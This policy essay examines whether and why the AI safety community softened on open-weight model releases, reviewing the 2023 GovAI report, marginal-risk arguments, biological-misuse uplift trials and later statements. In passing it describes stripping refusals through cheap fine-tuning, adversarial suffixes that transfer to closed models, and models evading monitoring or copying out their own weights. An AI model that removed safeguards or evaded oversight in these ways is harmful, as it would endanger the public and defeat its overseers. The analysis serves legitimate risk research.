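# Why the AI safety community softened on open weights: evidence, dependence or politics

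## What was the dispute over open weights, and where did the safety community stand in 2023?

A large AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A developer trains the model by running huge quantities of text or other data through it and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which a group of governments commissioned. Anyone who has the finished weights does not need to repeat that spending.

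Developers therefore have to decide who gets a model's weights. In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic kept their main models closed, which means they kept the weights to themselves and offered access through apps and programming interfaces. Meta made Llama 2 open-weight by letting anyone download its weights. People often call open-weight models "open source", but the term is loose because most such releases leave out the training data and code, and Llama's licence carries restrictions that open-source software does not. These differences matter little to the question of danger, because the weights are enough to run and alter a model, and a person planning an attack will not worry about breaching a licence.

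The dispute was over whether developers should go on publishing weights as models became more capable.

### What a holder of the weights can do

A closed model runs on machines its developer controls, and users send it requests and get replies. The developer can therefore filter requests, keep records, close an account, or quickly replace the model with a corrected one. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it a little further on their own examples, but the developer can inspect those examples first.

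A person with the weights works under no such supervision. The easiest safeguard to remove is the safety filter, which is often separate software added at the end. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) reported in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that deleting a single line of code was enough to disable the filter on the image generator Stable Diffusion. Safeguards trained into the weights take more effort to remove, but a holder can fine-tune those away as well. Training in a new dangerous ability is harder still, because it requires a suitable dataset. Seger and colleagues estimated that the basic skill needed for fine-tuning is roughly what a graduate course in machine learning teaches.

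Open weights can also help people attack closed models. In 2023 researchers used two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that defeat a model's safeguards when a user adds them to a request. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were not public.

The largest Llama 2 model did not take much money to train, run or store. Seger and colleagues estimated that training it cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million. Running it required two rented graphics processors, at about $4 an hour in total, and its file of around 129 gigabytes would fit on a cheap portable drive.

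Most people use this freedom for ordinary purposes. They adapt models to medical note-taking or to languages that large companies neglect, and they can run them on their own machines to keep sensitive records in-house. Researchers can read and change a model's internal activations, which a normal programming interface does not allow. Interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, depends on this access.

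### Why a developer cannot take a release back

Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues regard that as a significant barrier to casual misuse. Removal does little to stop a motivated person, who can find a copy elsewhere or may already have one.

The developer of a closed model can also correct a flaw for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. An ordinary software patch improves the program for the person who installs it, but a safety patch usually makes a model do less, so the users who most concern the developer have the least reason to install it. Licences offer little help either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models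 for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly forbade.

Weights can leak even when a developer tries to keep them closed. Meta at first released LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, only to researchers it had approved case by case, but about a week later the weights were circulating on the internet.

Still, a developer cannot take weights back once it has published them, which is a reason to wait when the danger is uncertain. The strength of that reason depends on how much people who would have used the model well lose by waiting.

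### Who belongs to the safety community

The safety community is an informal group of researchers, organisations, funders and writers whose main concern is that AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen traces part of it to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong. He traces another part to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and its largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). By Justen's count, the funder has put more than $530 million into AI risk since 2016; he discloses that it also funds his employer. According to *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, these overlapping communities have merged into one that sustains itself through web forums, career advice and forecasting, among other things. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, prominent scientists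 such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the community, and it became considerably broader.

Members of the AI safety community agree that the danger is serious, but they have never agreed on what to do about it. Yudkowsky argued in *Time* in 2023 that the world should shut down advanced AI development. Other members worked at Anthropic, which was building some of the world's most advanced models. Justen writes that some see Anthropic as a hypocrite and others see it as the cautious company that might save the day. People who disagree about whether to build the technology at all will not share one policy on how to distribute it. So "the community's position on open weights" can only mean a view that many of its prominent members held and published. The fullest statement of that view for 2023 is the report by Seger and colleagues.

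### The case for restraint

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, published the report in September 2023. It had more than twenty authors from universities, think tanks and policy institutes, and according to a notice on the first page, not every author endorsed every claim. Filan (2023), who interviewed lead author Elizabeth Seger that November, introduced her as a researcher on AI democratisation, so she was no obvious opponent of openness. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a group that releases open models, was among those who commented on the report.

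The reasoning began with where capabilities seemed to be heading. Seger and colleagues were concerned with extreme risks, meaning significant physical harm or disruption of key functions of society. They cited tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, as one yardstick. They were chiefly worried about biological and chemical weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. They accepted that the models of the day arguably did not yet pose such risks, but they saw early signs of dangerous abilities and quoted Anthropic's July 2023 estimate that substantial help with biological misuse might be two to three years away.

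Seger and colleagues then addressed the best argument from the history of software, that openness tends to help defenders more than attackers. When code is public, more people look for flaws, a patch usually removes a flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch to users. They doubted that this would hold for AI. Researchers understand the inner workings of large models too poorly to find the source of a fault reliably. The available fixes tend to be partial, some kinds of misuse require changes in society rather than in the model, and nobody can make downstream users update. Using a framework by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, they concluded that publication would increasingly favour attackers as models improved.

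They accurately called that conclusion tentative. The whole case depends on this step, which is based on reasoning about how AI differs from software, not on measured harm from any released model.

Finally, they argued that developers could get much of the benefit of openness in less risky ways. A developer could release a model in stages and watch how people used it, let vetted researchers download the weights, build interfaces for research, or pay outsiders to find faults. They acknowledged that these were not full substitutes. A company that chooses its own auditors may choose friendly ones, and outside researchers may not know enough about a secret model to ask for the access they need.

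The report conceded a good deal to the other side. Its authors wrote that open release had so far brought large net benefits for most software and AI development, and they examined three of those benefits at length:

- **Outside evaluation.** Open weights let many more people look for faults, especially the complex ones that appear only after somebody modifies the model. For simple bugs, the authors thought, reporting schemes and bounties would do nearly as well.
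- **Faster progress.** New applications gain most, because developers can adapt a model to their own product. Safety research gains as well, and interpretability needs full or nearly full access. In 2023, though, interpretability methods were not yet mature enough to work on the largest models, so the authors expected little immediate gain from opening those.
- **Distributed control.** Openness gives smaller developers a say in how people use AI. It does not give them the computing power to train a leading model from scratch, and the original developer can fold their improvements back into its own products.

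The paper limited its conclusion to "highly capable" models, defined as those that perform well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. It deliberately avoided the word "frontier", because the frontier moves and a model some way behind it could still be dangerous. Even among highly capable models, the paper said only that *some* would be too risky to open, "at least initially", since society might later build up its defences. A footnote states that the paper did not claim existing models were already too risky and made no prediction about the next generation. The paper called for developers to carry out a serious risk assessment before each release, including tests of what a model could do after hostile fine-tuning, and to be willing to withhold the weights if the risks outweighed the benefits. It also called for governments to enforce this where the stakes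 were high, through liability law or licensing if necessary.

The report is not perfectly consistent about the next generation of models. It makes no prediction about whether they will be capable enough to pose extreme risks, but elsewhere Seger and colleagues call it "prudent to assume" that they could be. A reader in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that the time for restraint was close. But the report's claim was conditional and it never called for a general ban, so later statements by members of the community should be compared with the conditional claim.

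### What advocates of openness replied

That autumn more than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, among them Yann LeCun of Meta, Andrew Ng, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, and Biderman. They acknowledged that people can misuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary ones. They argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation would concentrate power in a few companies. The statement is short and offers more assertion than evidence. In December, Stanford HAI's policy brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) made a more precise objection. It called for more attention to marginal risk, which is the danger an open release adds to what already exists. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, published on AI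 as Normal Technology by the same authors, asked whether people had overstated the risks of open models and given too little weight to the benefits.

### Measuring the added danger

Two terms recur in every later round of the argument, and an example can explain them. In a hypothetical study, researchers give 200 people a harmless task that resembles a step in making a weapon. One hundred of them may use only internet search, and 10 succeed. The other 100 may also use an AI model, and 12 succeed.

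Uplift is the improvement that the model brings over the tools people would otherwise use. If 12% of people succeed with the model and 10% succeed without it, the uplift is 2 percentage points in absolute terms and 20% in relative terms. Both figures are correct, so a writer can choose whichever suits an aim to alarm or reassure. The absolute figure is more useful for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. If 50 people try, 2 points means one more success, which is negligible for petty fraud but terrible for an engineered pandemic.

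The experiment itself, however, settles very little. The standard error of the difference between the groups is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 100) ≈ 0.044,

or 4.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to +11 points. The result is compatible with a model that gets in people's way and with one that doubles their success rate. Even if the model were useless, a gap of two or more people in one direction or the other would turn up by chance in nearly three out of four such experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, the researchers would need around 3,800 people in each group. A small study that finds no significant uplift has therefore not shown that there is none.

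Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technology already pose. Suppose 12 people in 100 succeed at the task using a model that anyone can already download, and a company releases another that works equally well. The new model still has an uplift of 2 points over search, but its marginal risk on this task is zero because attackers could already use the first model.

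This is a sensible way to judge a single release, but it works poorly for a long series. If each new model raises the success rate by one percentage point, every release looks acceptable, yet ten releases take the rate from 10% to 20%. Bengio and colleagues warn of this kind of accumulation. The problem is worse because open weights can't be recalled, so each release permanently raises the baseline for judging the next.

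### Misuse and loss of control

The example concerns only misuse, in which people deliberately use a model to do harm. Loss of control is a different danger, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot correct. AI takeover is the extreme case. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for loss of control: the system must be able to undermine human control, it must have a tendency to do so, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. The two dangers can overlap, since a person might deliberately instruct a system to escape control.

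Open weights affect the risks of misuse and loss of control differently. Publishing the weights of a capable model bears directly on misuse, because it lets more people use the model without supervision. A loss of control could begin inside the company that built the system, even if the weights were never released. Publication might then make matters worse, by letting careless people run a badly behaved model without safeguards, or better, by letting more researchers discover what is wrong with it. Seger and colleagues wrote mostly about misuse. They mentioned models that evade monitoring or copy out their own weights, but called such abilities "more speculative". Their case for restraint is therefore much stronger as a response to misuse than to loss of control.

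## Did the safety community change its position?

"Softening" on open weights can mean several things. A researcher might stop believing that publishing a capable model's weights does more harm than good, or she might still believe it but give up on a law against it because she doubts that any government could enforce one. An organisation might still want the law but put its effort into other campaigns, or stop mentioning the subject. From outside, each of these looks like less opposition. Some are harder to document than others, because people state their beliefs in papers but leave little evidence when they stop mentioning a subject.

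### Opinion in 2023

The nearest thing to a measurement of the community's view is a survey from the spring of 2023, reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). It was sent to 92 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Of those who answered the relevant question, 57% strongly agreed that companies should not open-source powerful models unless they could show that doing so was sufficiently safe, while 14% disagreed. The statement puts the burden of proof on the developer but doesn't rule out open-sourcing, and it concerns what companies should do, not what the law should require. Schuett and Dreksler also worked on the report that Elizabeth Seger led later that year, so the survey and the report aren't fully independent evidence of what the community thought.

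Nobody appears to have asked experts the same question again. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a 2025 poll in which AI experts split over banning future open-source models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction. The difference between that split and the 57% is not good evidence of a shift, because a ban is a much stronger measure than a burden of proof. Even an exact repeat of the earlier survey would detect only a large change. If all 51 people answered, the standard error of the 57% figure is √(0.57 × 0.43 / 51) ≈ 0.07, so two surveys of that size would have to differ by about 19 percentage points to make chance an implausible explanation. The case for a shift therefore depends on what particular people and organisations wrote.

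Some in the safety community were categorical. *Market Beliefs* quotes Yudkowsky in 2023 calling open-sourcing "just sheer catastrophe". Seger and her co-authors were much more careful, but their caveats were sometimes lost when others cited them. After President Biden's executive order on AI that October, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, collected quotations for and against opening models. It listed as opposition the sentence in which Seger and colleagues limited their worry to "some highly capable foundation models likely to be developed in the near future", so a reader of the list would have mistaken a conditional forecast for a settled position.

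It is also unclear how many people had thought the matter through. *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad*, a LessWrong discussion, concerns the specific claim that publishing weights brings forward the arrival of human-level AI. One participant suggested that the claim spread because supporters repeated it to one another and doubters deferred to the community. Another replied that outsiders did more to spread it, because it made AI safety look dangerous as well as foolish. These are only impressions, but people can easily drop a view they hold out of deference, and some of the later "softening" may have happened this way.

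### Elizabeth Seger

Seger is the most useful individual case because she led the most thorough warning of 2023 and kept working on the subject. Filan noted that her work at the Centre for the Governance of AI also covered the regulation of open-source AI.

She then moved to Demos, a British think tank, and co-wrote *Open horizons*. Demos published the report with Mozilla, the organisation behind the 2023 joint statement in favour of openness. The report drew on an expert workshop in June 2024. OpenMined, which took part, described the recommendations in its announcement as ways to pursue the benefits of openness while managing the risks. They include outside oversight of closed models as well as open ones.

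By October 2026 she was at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, and *MIT Technology Review* consulted her for an article titled "Open models have real benefits. Do they outweigh the risks?" According to a digest of the article, *Media Monitor* (2026), she said the clearest argument for open models was that they prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good.

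That is a real change of emphasis, since in 2023 Seger and her co-authors examined the same benefit and found it limited. Still, a person can name the best argument for something without concluding that it is worth the risk. In March 2026 she also co-wrote a paper warning that open-weight models could soon cross critical capability thresholds. Her employer, the Tony Blair Institute, has urged European countries, Britain and Japan to make open-source AI a national priority, but an employer's position is weak evidence of what its staff think. Seger is not known to have withdrawn her original claim about the most dangerous models since 2023, though her attention has moved from whether to publish weights to how to manage the results.

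### Stephen Casper

Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher, works on making safeguards harder to remove. In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, he described such models as wonderful, terrible and inevitable.

By "wonderful" he meant that they spread power and make a lot of safety research possible. He thought this benefit was hard to overstate and said it might be necessary for any good future with AI.

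The harm was already visible. A search on Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated" (meaning that someone has removed a model's refusals) turned up about 7,000 models that users had altered to remove their safeguards. Casper also cited the Internet Watch Foundation, which found that people who make sexual images of children prefer open models because they can run them offline, where nobody moderates the output. He called non-consensual sexual imagery one of the first areas in which AI was doing widespread and devastating harm. These harms fall far below the yardstick of tens of thousands of deaths that Seger and colleagues had used, but they are already happening.

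The word "inevitable" matters most for policy. Since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that drew worldwide attention, a powerful new open-weight model had appeared every few weeks. If these releases will continue whatever safety researchers say, researchers gain little by arguing about whether they should. Casper instead asked the safety community to manage the risk. The most promising method he described was to remove hazardous biology from the training data, which made models roughly ten times more resistant to tampering than earlier methods applied after training. Those methods usually failed within a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at best.

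The talk presented a research agenda that Casper, O'Brien and colleagues had recently put online and that a journal published in March 2026. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* sets out 16 unsolved problems, from filtering data to tracing where an altered model came from. People from both sides of the 2023 dispute worked on it. They include Seger, Bengio, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, as well as Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman, who had co-written the 2023 Stanford brief that pressed the marginal-risk objection.

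They could do so partly because Casper and colleagues cover only technical safeguards and put governance outside the paper's scope, so people could sign it without taking a position on the disputed question of whether a developer should publish a given model. Casper's talk shows where a well-informed researcher stood in late 2025, but it doesn't record what he thought in 2023, so it doesn't show that he had changed his position.

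### Conditions, laws and campaigns

Other statements from the period also set conditions, but different ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a broad consensus had formed by January 2025 that people should judge openness by its marginal risk. The Stanford critics had asked for this standard. Accepting it was a concession on method, because evaluators can agree on what to compare without agreeing in advance on the result.

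Two months later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) gave a firmer answer. It granted that publishing weights has clear benefits, including for safety research, and asked for a cost-benefit analysis of each release. But it said publishing the weights of any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, such as one with expert-level knowledge of virology, was irresponsible. This is very nearly the position Seger and colleagues took in 2023, with a more definite threshold.

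In a thread copied from Twitter to the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer argues for a strong presumption in favour of open source and credits it with much of the progress in interpretability. The writer nevertheless expects attack to outpace defence in the long run, because human bodies remain vulnerable however well a country protects its infrastructure. A state such as North Korea worries the writer more than terrorists do. The writer proposes a rule modelled on computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor before telling the public. If open models looked likely to catch up with closed ones, the law would require a waiting period before release, during which defenders could use the new model, perhaps through a programming interface. The period would have a fixed length so that officials and special interests could not extend it indefinitely.

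This fairly sympathetic writer thought open models should ideally trail the frontier by a year or two, and believed they already did. By March 2026, Casper and colleagues were citing estimates of 6 to 12 months. The gap had therefore shrunk below the writer's ideal, though open models had not yet caught up.

Mixed positions like this became common. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argued that better safeguards, a better-prepared society and new standards could make open models safer, and complained that governments promoting openness had barely addressed the risks. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2025 for using the time before an AI ability spreads to prepare defences.

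Support for an outright ban is harder to find after 2024. *Market Beliefs* records that proposals to ban publishing the weights of sufficiently powerful systems circulated around that year's AI summit in South Korea. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was insisting that his company had never advocated a ban. Two months later, according to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic argued that the freely available Chinese model GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks. The company evidently believed this release was dangerous but still did not call for a ban.

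In August 2026, Scott Alexander looked for the leaders of the anti-open-weights side and found none. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that most AI safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral" and that he knew of none that made the issue central to its activism. A few had proposed policies that would rule out open weights, but they treated this as collateral damage. Alexander belongs to the community and writes for it, so he is well placed to notice a campaign, though he admitted that he did not follow every group.

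Some of the community's most widely read forecasts also leave out open models. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a post from February 2026, points out that Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology" runs to nearly 20,000 words without mentioning them. The post makes the same complaint about *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. Kokotajlo had answered, though he said he was not confident, that a minor lab might publish the equal of an early-2027 closed model in 2028, but that by then governments and companies would have far stronger systems that would catch any terrorist who used it. The post reports that several forecasters were asked the same question and most often gave this reason.

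| Date | Who | Belief about harm | Law | Campaign or silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Yudkowsky | Publishing is a catastrophe | Shut down advanced AI development | Argued publicly for a shutdown |
| September 2023 | Seger and colleagues | Some future models too risky to publish at first | Liability or licensing where stakes are high | Recommendations only |
| March 2025 | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Clear benefits, but not for models that could create weapons of mass destruction | Testing and independent evaluation before release | Recommendations only |
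| 2025 | Kokotajlo | Obvious risks, probably little effect on events | None proposed | Left open models out of his scenario |
| Late 2025 | Casper | Great benefits and great harms | None proposed | Called for work on safeguards |
| August 2026 | Alexander | Expects serious misuse, then a ban | Would not press for a ban now | Neutral by choice |
| October 2026 | Seger | Preventing concentrated power is the clearest case for openness | None reported | Comment to the press |

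### Is the shift only apparent?

Perhaps the safety community did not change its position, and the dangerous models had not yet arrived. The 2023 warning was about future systems, so someone could have fully accepted it and still not objected to any of the open releases of 2024 and 2025. They would have appeared to soften without changing their view.

This explanation fits those two years well, but it fits 2026 less well. Casper and colleagues noted that closed developers had reported in 2025 that their models were approaching critical risk thresholds. With a lag of 6 to 12 months, open models would reach those thresholds during 2026. People who were only waiting for that should then have begun to object, but apart from Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 there is little sign that they did. Alexander found general neutrality in August, though by his account the industry expected open models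 to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A defender of this explanation can fairly reply that hacking, however damaging, is not the mass-casualty harm that Seger and colleagues mainly feared. But that reply doesn't cover everybody. One participant in the LessWrong discussion objected even to releases that were harmless in themselves, on the grounds that general enthusiasm for open source would make it harder to stop later, and people with that worry had no reason to wait for the threshold.

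The balance of opinion may also have shifted because new people joined the debate. Suppose 10 people write about open weights and 8 of them are opposed. Thirty newcomers then join, of whom 9 are opposed. The opposed share falls from 80% to about 43%, though nobody has changed their mind. Something like this probably happened, since the community grew a good deal after 2023 and the debate drew in specialists who had not taken part before. The 2023 report and the 2026 research agenda each had 22 authors, and only Seger worked on both. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety, reports that many researchers, policymakers and companies were starting to see openness as a benefit to safety rather than a risk. But advocates of openness wrote it, and the passage does not identify anyone who had previously thought otherwise.

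The opponents may also have gone quiet without changing their minds, and there is direct testimony for this. Alexander thinks open weights probably can't last, because he expects criminals to use them until governments respond with a ban. He stays neutral because he would rather spend the community's political capital elsewhere. Kokotajlo is silent because he thinks open models will matter little compared with the strongest closed ones. Neither man has concluded that publishing dangerous weights is safe. The February post expresses alarm about open models but still opposes regulating them for now, in the hope that somebody finds an alternative.

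Alexander reports one real change of mind. He objected to OpenAI's original plan in 2016 to share its work openly, because he imagined AI as an algorithm that could leak and turn anyone who had it into a leading developer. Open weights looked less frightening once it became clear that progress depended on enormous computing power, because someone who has the weights can use the model but can't easily build the next one. That was well understood by 2023, so it can't account for what people stopped saying afterwards.

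A few opponents of open weights never softened. Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still called for a worldwide halt to the development of superhuman AI, which would mean there were no superhuman models whose weights could be published. Hendrycks and his co-authors are just as firmly against releasing any model that could create weapons of mass destruction, although they welcome other releases.

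The shift is therefore real but narrower than it looks. Public support for legal limits faded, hardly anyone campaigned, and people spoke much more warmly about the benefits of open weights. But beliefs about publishing the most dangerous models changed little, at least among those who stated them.

### What each explanation predicts

Six explanations could account for this pattern, and several may be true together. Two, weak evidence of misuse and a new view of the main danger, imply that people changed their beliefs. American politics and strategic restraint could have quietened people whose beliefs stayed the same. Reliance on open models may have led people to value openness more, and the Chinese releases may have convinced them that withholding models is futile, without either making publication seem any less dangerous.

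Timing can separate only some of the explanations. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, so a change of tone in the following months fits both Chinese competition and American politics. Who moved first and what reasons they gave are more helpful evidence. The workshop behind *Open horizons* took place in June 2024, and the consensus on marginal risk formed before the end of January 2025. That was too early for R1 or Trump's return to have produced the consensus, which is a difficulty for both explanations.

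| Explanation | When views should shift | Who should move first | Reasons they should give | What would reverse the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak findings of misuse risk | After studies that find little uplift, whatever the political climate | Biosecurity specialists and others who read the studies closely | Models add little to what search already offers | A sound study that finds large uplift, or a serious attack that relied on an open model |
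| Researchers' reliance on open models | Gradually, as open models become good enough to be worth studying | Interpretability and safeguards researchers outside the big companies | Their work needs the weights | Secure, deep access to closed models for outside researchers |
| Chinese releases | Abruptly, after January 2025 | Policy analysts who had wanted American companies to hold back | Restraint in one country no longer keeps an ability from spreading | Chinese developers stop publishing, or fall far behind |
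| American politics | From the 2024 election onward, and more strongly when Washington debates the issue | Groups and companies that depend on goodwill in Washington; Europeans and academics later or not at all | Competition and freedom in public, the cost of opposition in private | A new administration, or public anger after an incident |
| A changed view of the main danger | At different times for different people, as they come to worry more about takeover or concentrated power | Loss-of-control researchers, with biosecurity specialists last | The worst outcomes begin inside the leading companies | Signs that open models could themselves escape control, or that mass-casualty misuse will come first |
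| Strategic restraint | When a campaign looks expensive and likely to fail; campaigning drops while stated beliefs hold steady | Advocacy groups and writers who think about political capital | Publication may do harm, but effort is better spent elsewhere | An incident or a political opening that makes action cheap |

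## Did studies of biological misuse show that the danger had been overstated?

If studies of misuse persuaded the safety community to soften, its members should have changed their views after reassuring results and cited those results when explaining the change. Biology is the natural place to check, because in 2023 a deliberately caused pandemic was the clearest example of a harm big enough to justify withholding a model's weights. Researchers have since run several experiments on whether models would help anybody cause one.

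### An experiment without a search-only group

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) described the best-known early experiment on an open model. The researchers recruited 17 people around Boston, from non-experts to biology graduate students, and asked them to play terrorists who wanted to obtain a historical pandemic virus. The participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of Meta's Llama 2. One was the ordinary chat version. Outside developers had fine-tuned the other to stop refusing, for about $200, and the researchers had trained it further on virology papers.

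The ordinary version nearly always refused to help, while the altered one nearly always tried, and all but one participant found the altered version much more useful. Nobody gathered enough information to obtain the virus in the one to three hours allowed, though one person came very close. The researchers checked the chat logs against a private list of the necessary facts but gave no overall effect size or margin of error.

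The experiment showed that people can strip out a model's refusals cheaply. It could not show uplift, because every participant had a model and there was no search-only group for comparison. Gopal and colleagues answered this objection by claiming only that models make information quicker and easier to use, not that they supply information people can't find elsewhere. That is plausible, but testing it would also have required a search-only group.

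They wrote that existing models had arguably not reached the point where open release does more harm than good, but their main conclusion was that future models would. They proposed making developers who publish weights, or let them leak, liable for any catastrophe above a set size and requiring them to insure against it.

A writer called 1a3orn soon attacked this body of evidence on LessWrong. *Propaganda or Science* checked every citation on biological risk in the report led by Elizabeth Seger and concluded that none supported its recommendations well. The best were statements by Anthropic, based on data that no outsider could see, and the rest ultimately depended on a single experiment without a control group. Commenters pointed out that 1a3orn had misdescribed the report as calling for a ban. But one of Gopal's co-authors accepted in the discussion that a search-only group would have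 made their experiment much more rigorous, and that their paper had not shown that existing open models significantly increase the risk.

### Two trials with a comparison group

In January 2024 two studies supplied the missing comparison. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported an exercise at RAND, an American research institute. Twelve teams of three planned a biological attack on paper over seven weeks, with up to 80 hours per member. Four teams could use only the internet, and the other eight could also use one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Experts in biology and security scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale.

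The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the teams without one averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points for the models' effect, so the exercise suggests that a large improvement is unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. No team produced a plan the experts considered satisfactory.

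Differences between people mattered more than access to a model. RAND added three teams with other backgrounds, and one of them, whose members knew a lot about language models but little about biology, got the highest score of all. Its members owed this mainly to careful reading of academic papers, not to the model. (Fewer experts scored that plan, and they did so less formally.)

RAND's exercise was seriously limited as evidence about open weights because it partly measured the effect of refusals, which someone with a model's weights can remove. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google.

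OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) came closer to that situation. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people with at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Participants answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and outside specialists scored the answers without knowing who had used the model. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 points for the students.

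The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards. The experts' larger gain therefore came under conditions more like those of an open model, but their knowledge could explain it equally well, since they asked more detailed questions.

Neither gain was statistically significant by the standard OpenAI used. Researchers who test many differences at once will find some flukes, so they usually require stronger evidence for each one, as OpenAI did. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested total accuracy alone. It also questioned whether the usual standard suits a warning system, because that standard protects against false alarms, and a missed danger may do far more harm.

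Both studies gave another reason for less concern, because they suggested that information might not be the main obstacle to an attack. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous material was already online, yet biological terrorism has remained rare. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 attacks with biological weapons among about 210,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, with a median death toll of zero. An attacker also needs equipment, materials and practical skill, and neither trial tested whether a model helps with those.

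### The demand for marginal evidence

Critics of the 2023 warnings soon developed their objection into a general method for assessing such claims. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, sets out six steps for anyone who says that open models increase a particular danger. The analyst should name the threat and the likely attacker, then establish how much of the harm already happens without open models and how well existing defences work. The remaining steps are to provide evidence of the risk that open models add, assess how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and state the assumptions and uncertainties.

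Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published analyses of misuse. The hackathon paper got full credit only for identifying the threat. Kapoor and colleagues found no evidence of marginal risk in it, because it did not compare the model with the internet or consider how easily people could get round the safeguards on closed models. They added that such gaps left a study insufficient by itself to show an increased risk, but did not make it wrong. They did, however, cite AI-generated sexual images of real people as a case where open models had created new risks.

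The framework works well for harms that have already begun. It is harder to apply to a model that hasn't been built yet, because the fourth step requires evidence that may not exist until after the weights are public. Seger and her co-authors were forecasting, and forecasts will always do badly on a test that requires current evidence.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) faced this difficulty a few months later, when it wrote a report on open weights that President Biden's executive order had requested. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which followed 332 public comments, assessed marginal risk by comparing open models with closed ones, with other technology such as search engines, and with open models already in circulation. It concluded that the evidence could not settle whether restrictions were warranted, or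 whether they ever would be. NTIA recommended that the government not restrict existing models, but watch for warning signs and be ready to act.

NTIA also stated that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift over the internet for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The trials did not support so strong a claim, since OpenAI had found a small and uncertain gain. The agency was more cautious about future models. It acknowledged that its report offered little insight into them, and that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might emerge only after a dangerous model had been released. It also warned that the existence of one unsafe model did not make it wise to release another.

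Nearly everybody now endorses comparing models with existing tools, but evaluators have been slow to do it. As late as November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reported that most evaluations still did not do so systematically.

### Less reassuring signs in 2025

In April 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44% of them correctly. Expert virologists, who could use the internet and received questions in their own specialisms, averaged about 22%. These results weakened the argument that models only repeat textbooks, because the questions tested knowledge that scientists usually pick up from colleagues. They did not show that a beginner could use that knowledge. A beginner may not know what to ask or notice when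 an answer is wrong.

A month later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against biological and other weapons. The company said it could no longer rule out the need for them, as it had for earlier models, though it had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require them. In one of its own small trials, people with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on a written planning task as people with only the internet. In July 2023, 22 months before the release, the company had estimated that such help might be two to three years away.

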